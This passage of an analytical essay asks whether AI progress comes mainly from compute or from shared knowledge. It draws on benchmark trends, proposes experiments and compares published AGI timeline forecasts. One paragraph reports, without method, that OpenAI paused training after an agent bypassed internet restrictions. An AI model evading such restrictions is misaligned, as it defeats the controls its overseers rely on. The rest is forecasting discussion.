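Epoch AI's public scores show something similar. Anthropic's models improved by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (or 18 if the period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July). But the frontier as a whole kept rising by about 14 points a year. Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the start of the faster period and slightly ahead by June, so some of its speedup may have come from catching up, which is easier than leading.

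METR also had scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models make it much harder to argue that there was one step up, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

These results fit neither account well. Progress nearly doubled in speed without a matching change in resources, if "resources" means training compute. A supporter of the threshold account could reply that the AI assistants also run on chips, and that a company with fewer chips couldn't have used them as much. The knowledge-exchange account struggles to explain why all this happened inside a single company that shared little of what it learned. Anthropic's staff using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they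 would be without AI. If that is roughly right, something other than researchers' labour must be limiting the pace, and compute for experiments is an obvious candidate. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He evidently thinks that competitors could speed up just by learning what Anthropic knows. The knowledge-exchange account predicts this, and McCandlish is in a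 good position to judge. But he also called the information commercially sensitive, and companies keep such information secret even when it isn't worth much.

### Experiments that could break the tie

Any experiment needs a reliable measure of ability, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Better statistics can help a little. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a version of Epoch AI's index that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models, though its scores may not match the older ones exactly.

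The most direct way to separate compute from methods is to train old methods at a new scale and new methods at an old scale. Suppose an old model scores 130 and a new one, with better methods and more compute, scores 150. Researchers would then train the two missing combinations. Here are three invented outcomes:

| Outcome | Old methods, new scale | New methods, old scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compute did most of the work | 147 | 133 |
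| Methods did most of the work | 133 | 147 |
| Each needs the other | 135 | 135 |

A score of 133 for old methods at the new scale would count against the resource-threshold account, because the extra chips would have added very little. A score of 133 for new methods at the old scale would count against the knowledge-exchange account, because a laboratory with every published method but few chips would gain almost nothing from those methods. In the third outcome, there is no general answer to which input matters more.

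Gundlach and colleagues have tried this with small networks and found that some methods help more at larger scale, which points toward the third outcome. Nobody is likely to run the full test at the frontier, because it would mean spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that everyone expects to be obsolete. A test at a hundredth of that scale would be affordable and would still use far larger networks than Gundlach and colleagues did.

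Examples of new methods at roughly an old scale are easier to find. Meta's LLaMA-33B, released in February 2023, scores 107 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scores 145. It has about the same number of weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Small models therefore gained about 12 points a year, slightly more than the frontier did over the same period. This is weaker evidence for methods than it looks, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in training compute, and small models may owe part of the gain to distillation from larger ones.

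A second experiment would remove one community's contributions from the training data. Researchers could train two identical models with the same compute, one with Stack Overflow's text and one with an equal amount of other text in its place. Even if they didn't replace the text, the dataset would lose only 30 billion of its 10 trillion tokens, or 0.3%, and the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that the error from limited text would rise by about 0.1%. If the model without Stack Overflow did much worse at programming, and the gap stayed the same in larger models, that would count against treating data as a quantity that money can replace. If slightly more compute or some model-generated exercises closed the gap, that would count against the claim that progress depends on particular communities.

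Developers often compare datasets on small models, but none of the leading laboratories seems to have published a test like this for a frontier model. Removing all of Stack Overflow's content would be hard, because other websites have copied its answers and language models repeat them. The test would also measure only the value of the archive. To measure the value of continuing participation, researchers would have to remove just the recent posts and ask the models about recent software.

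A third experiment would compare equally funded groups with and without access to each other's results. Twenty teams could compete to train a small model as quickly as possible, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. Ten would see each other's code every day and ten would work alone. If the isolated teams did just as well after three months, that would count heavily against the knowledge-exchange account. To test the resource-threshold account, the organisers could give some of the sharing teams a tenth as many chips as the other teams. If those teams still beat the isolated ones, that would be evidence that having more chips matters less than the account implies.

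Psychologists have run similar experiments with people, with mixed results, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned AI researchers to share or not. Prime Intellect came closest in its speedrun experiment, where it ran its agents with and without published ideas. An experiment with AI agents as the participants would need little compute. The 14,000 chip-hours that Prime Intellect used would give each of twenty teams 700. The organisers would have to measure the variety of ideas as well as the best result in each condition. The experiment would test only small-scale research, where ideas are easy to try.

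### What a halt in training would show

The fourth test would be a long halt in large training runs while research continued. It would count against the resource-threshold account if scores kept rising by nearly 14 points a year for two or three years, and against the knowledge-exchange account if progress almost stopped even though researchers kept publishing and sharing. The halt would also have to cover reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate answers, or developers would move their chips to those uses.

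The halt would have to be long because the index is noisy. For a model released in early September 2026, Epoch AI's trend predicts a score of about 165, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. If a halt cut progress from 14 points a year to 7, the frontier would take about six months to fall below the predicted interval, or longer if companies still had unreleased models that were already finished.

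The pauses of 2026 were much too short for this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios report that OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Even if a two-week pause had stopped all progress, the index would have been only about half a point lower.

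In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause that would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. Because it restricted both research and large training runs, it doesn't meet the test's requirement that one stop while the other continues. Other companies also kept working. The Indian Express reports that METR found Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October.

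Export controls are a longer-lasting test of limited compute, but Chinese laboratories could still learn from American models trained without those limits. A worldwide halt would leave no such models to learn from.

### How forecasts depend on the account

The choice between the accounts affects distant forecasts much more than near ones. We can see this by applying the three sets of weights from the collinearity example to a scenario that starts at the beginning of 2027. Compute and ideas grow at their present rates until the end of 2030. Then either compute or ideas slows to 1.5-fold growth a year, which is roughly the improvement in hardware alone.

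| Weights | AGI needs 4 more units | AGI needs 8, and compute slows after 2030 | AGI needs 8, and ideas slow after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | End of 2030 | 2046 | End of 2034 |
| Half and half | End of 2030 | 2037 | 2036 |
| Ideas only | End of 2030 | End of 2034 | 2041 |

All three give the same date if AGI is four units away, but their dates differ by as much as 12 years if it is eight units away, even though all three fit the past perfectly. Nobody knows how many units AGI needs, so the dates can't be used as forecasts.

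Published forecasts show a similar pattern. The AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI progress, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In a later update, the group said its timelines had shortened slightly again.

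The group's original model uses METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. This is an input threshold, but better methods help reach it as much as chips do. In a discussion of the model, the AI Futures Project explained that the model's later dates are more spread out partly because compute and human labour grow more slowly further in the future. Someone who thought progress depended mostly on shared ideas would have less reason to expect that slowdown.

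METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a later date for a more demanding milestone. Its result depends most on how quickly software improvements run into diminishing returns and how quickly AI takes over research tasks as effective compute grows. It doesn't list how freely laboratories share their results among its main uncertainties, although a change in sharing could affect how fast software improves.

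The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

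The panel's forecast is about 20 years later than Kokotajlo's, but much of the gap comes from what each was predicting. The institute's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an Automated Coder only has to be good at software. The two accounts predict different intervals between these milestones. If progress depends mainly on resources, and an AI company can use its automated coders to make its chips far more productive, the other occupations might follow within a few years. If it depends mainly on exchange, each occupation will take time, because someone has to gather what its practitioners know and find out whether the AI's ideas work. The length of the interval could therefore be a test of the two accounts, provided that compute growth doesn't change too much in the meantime.
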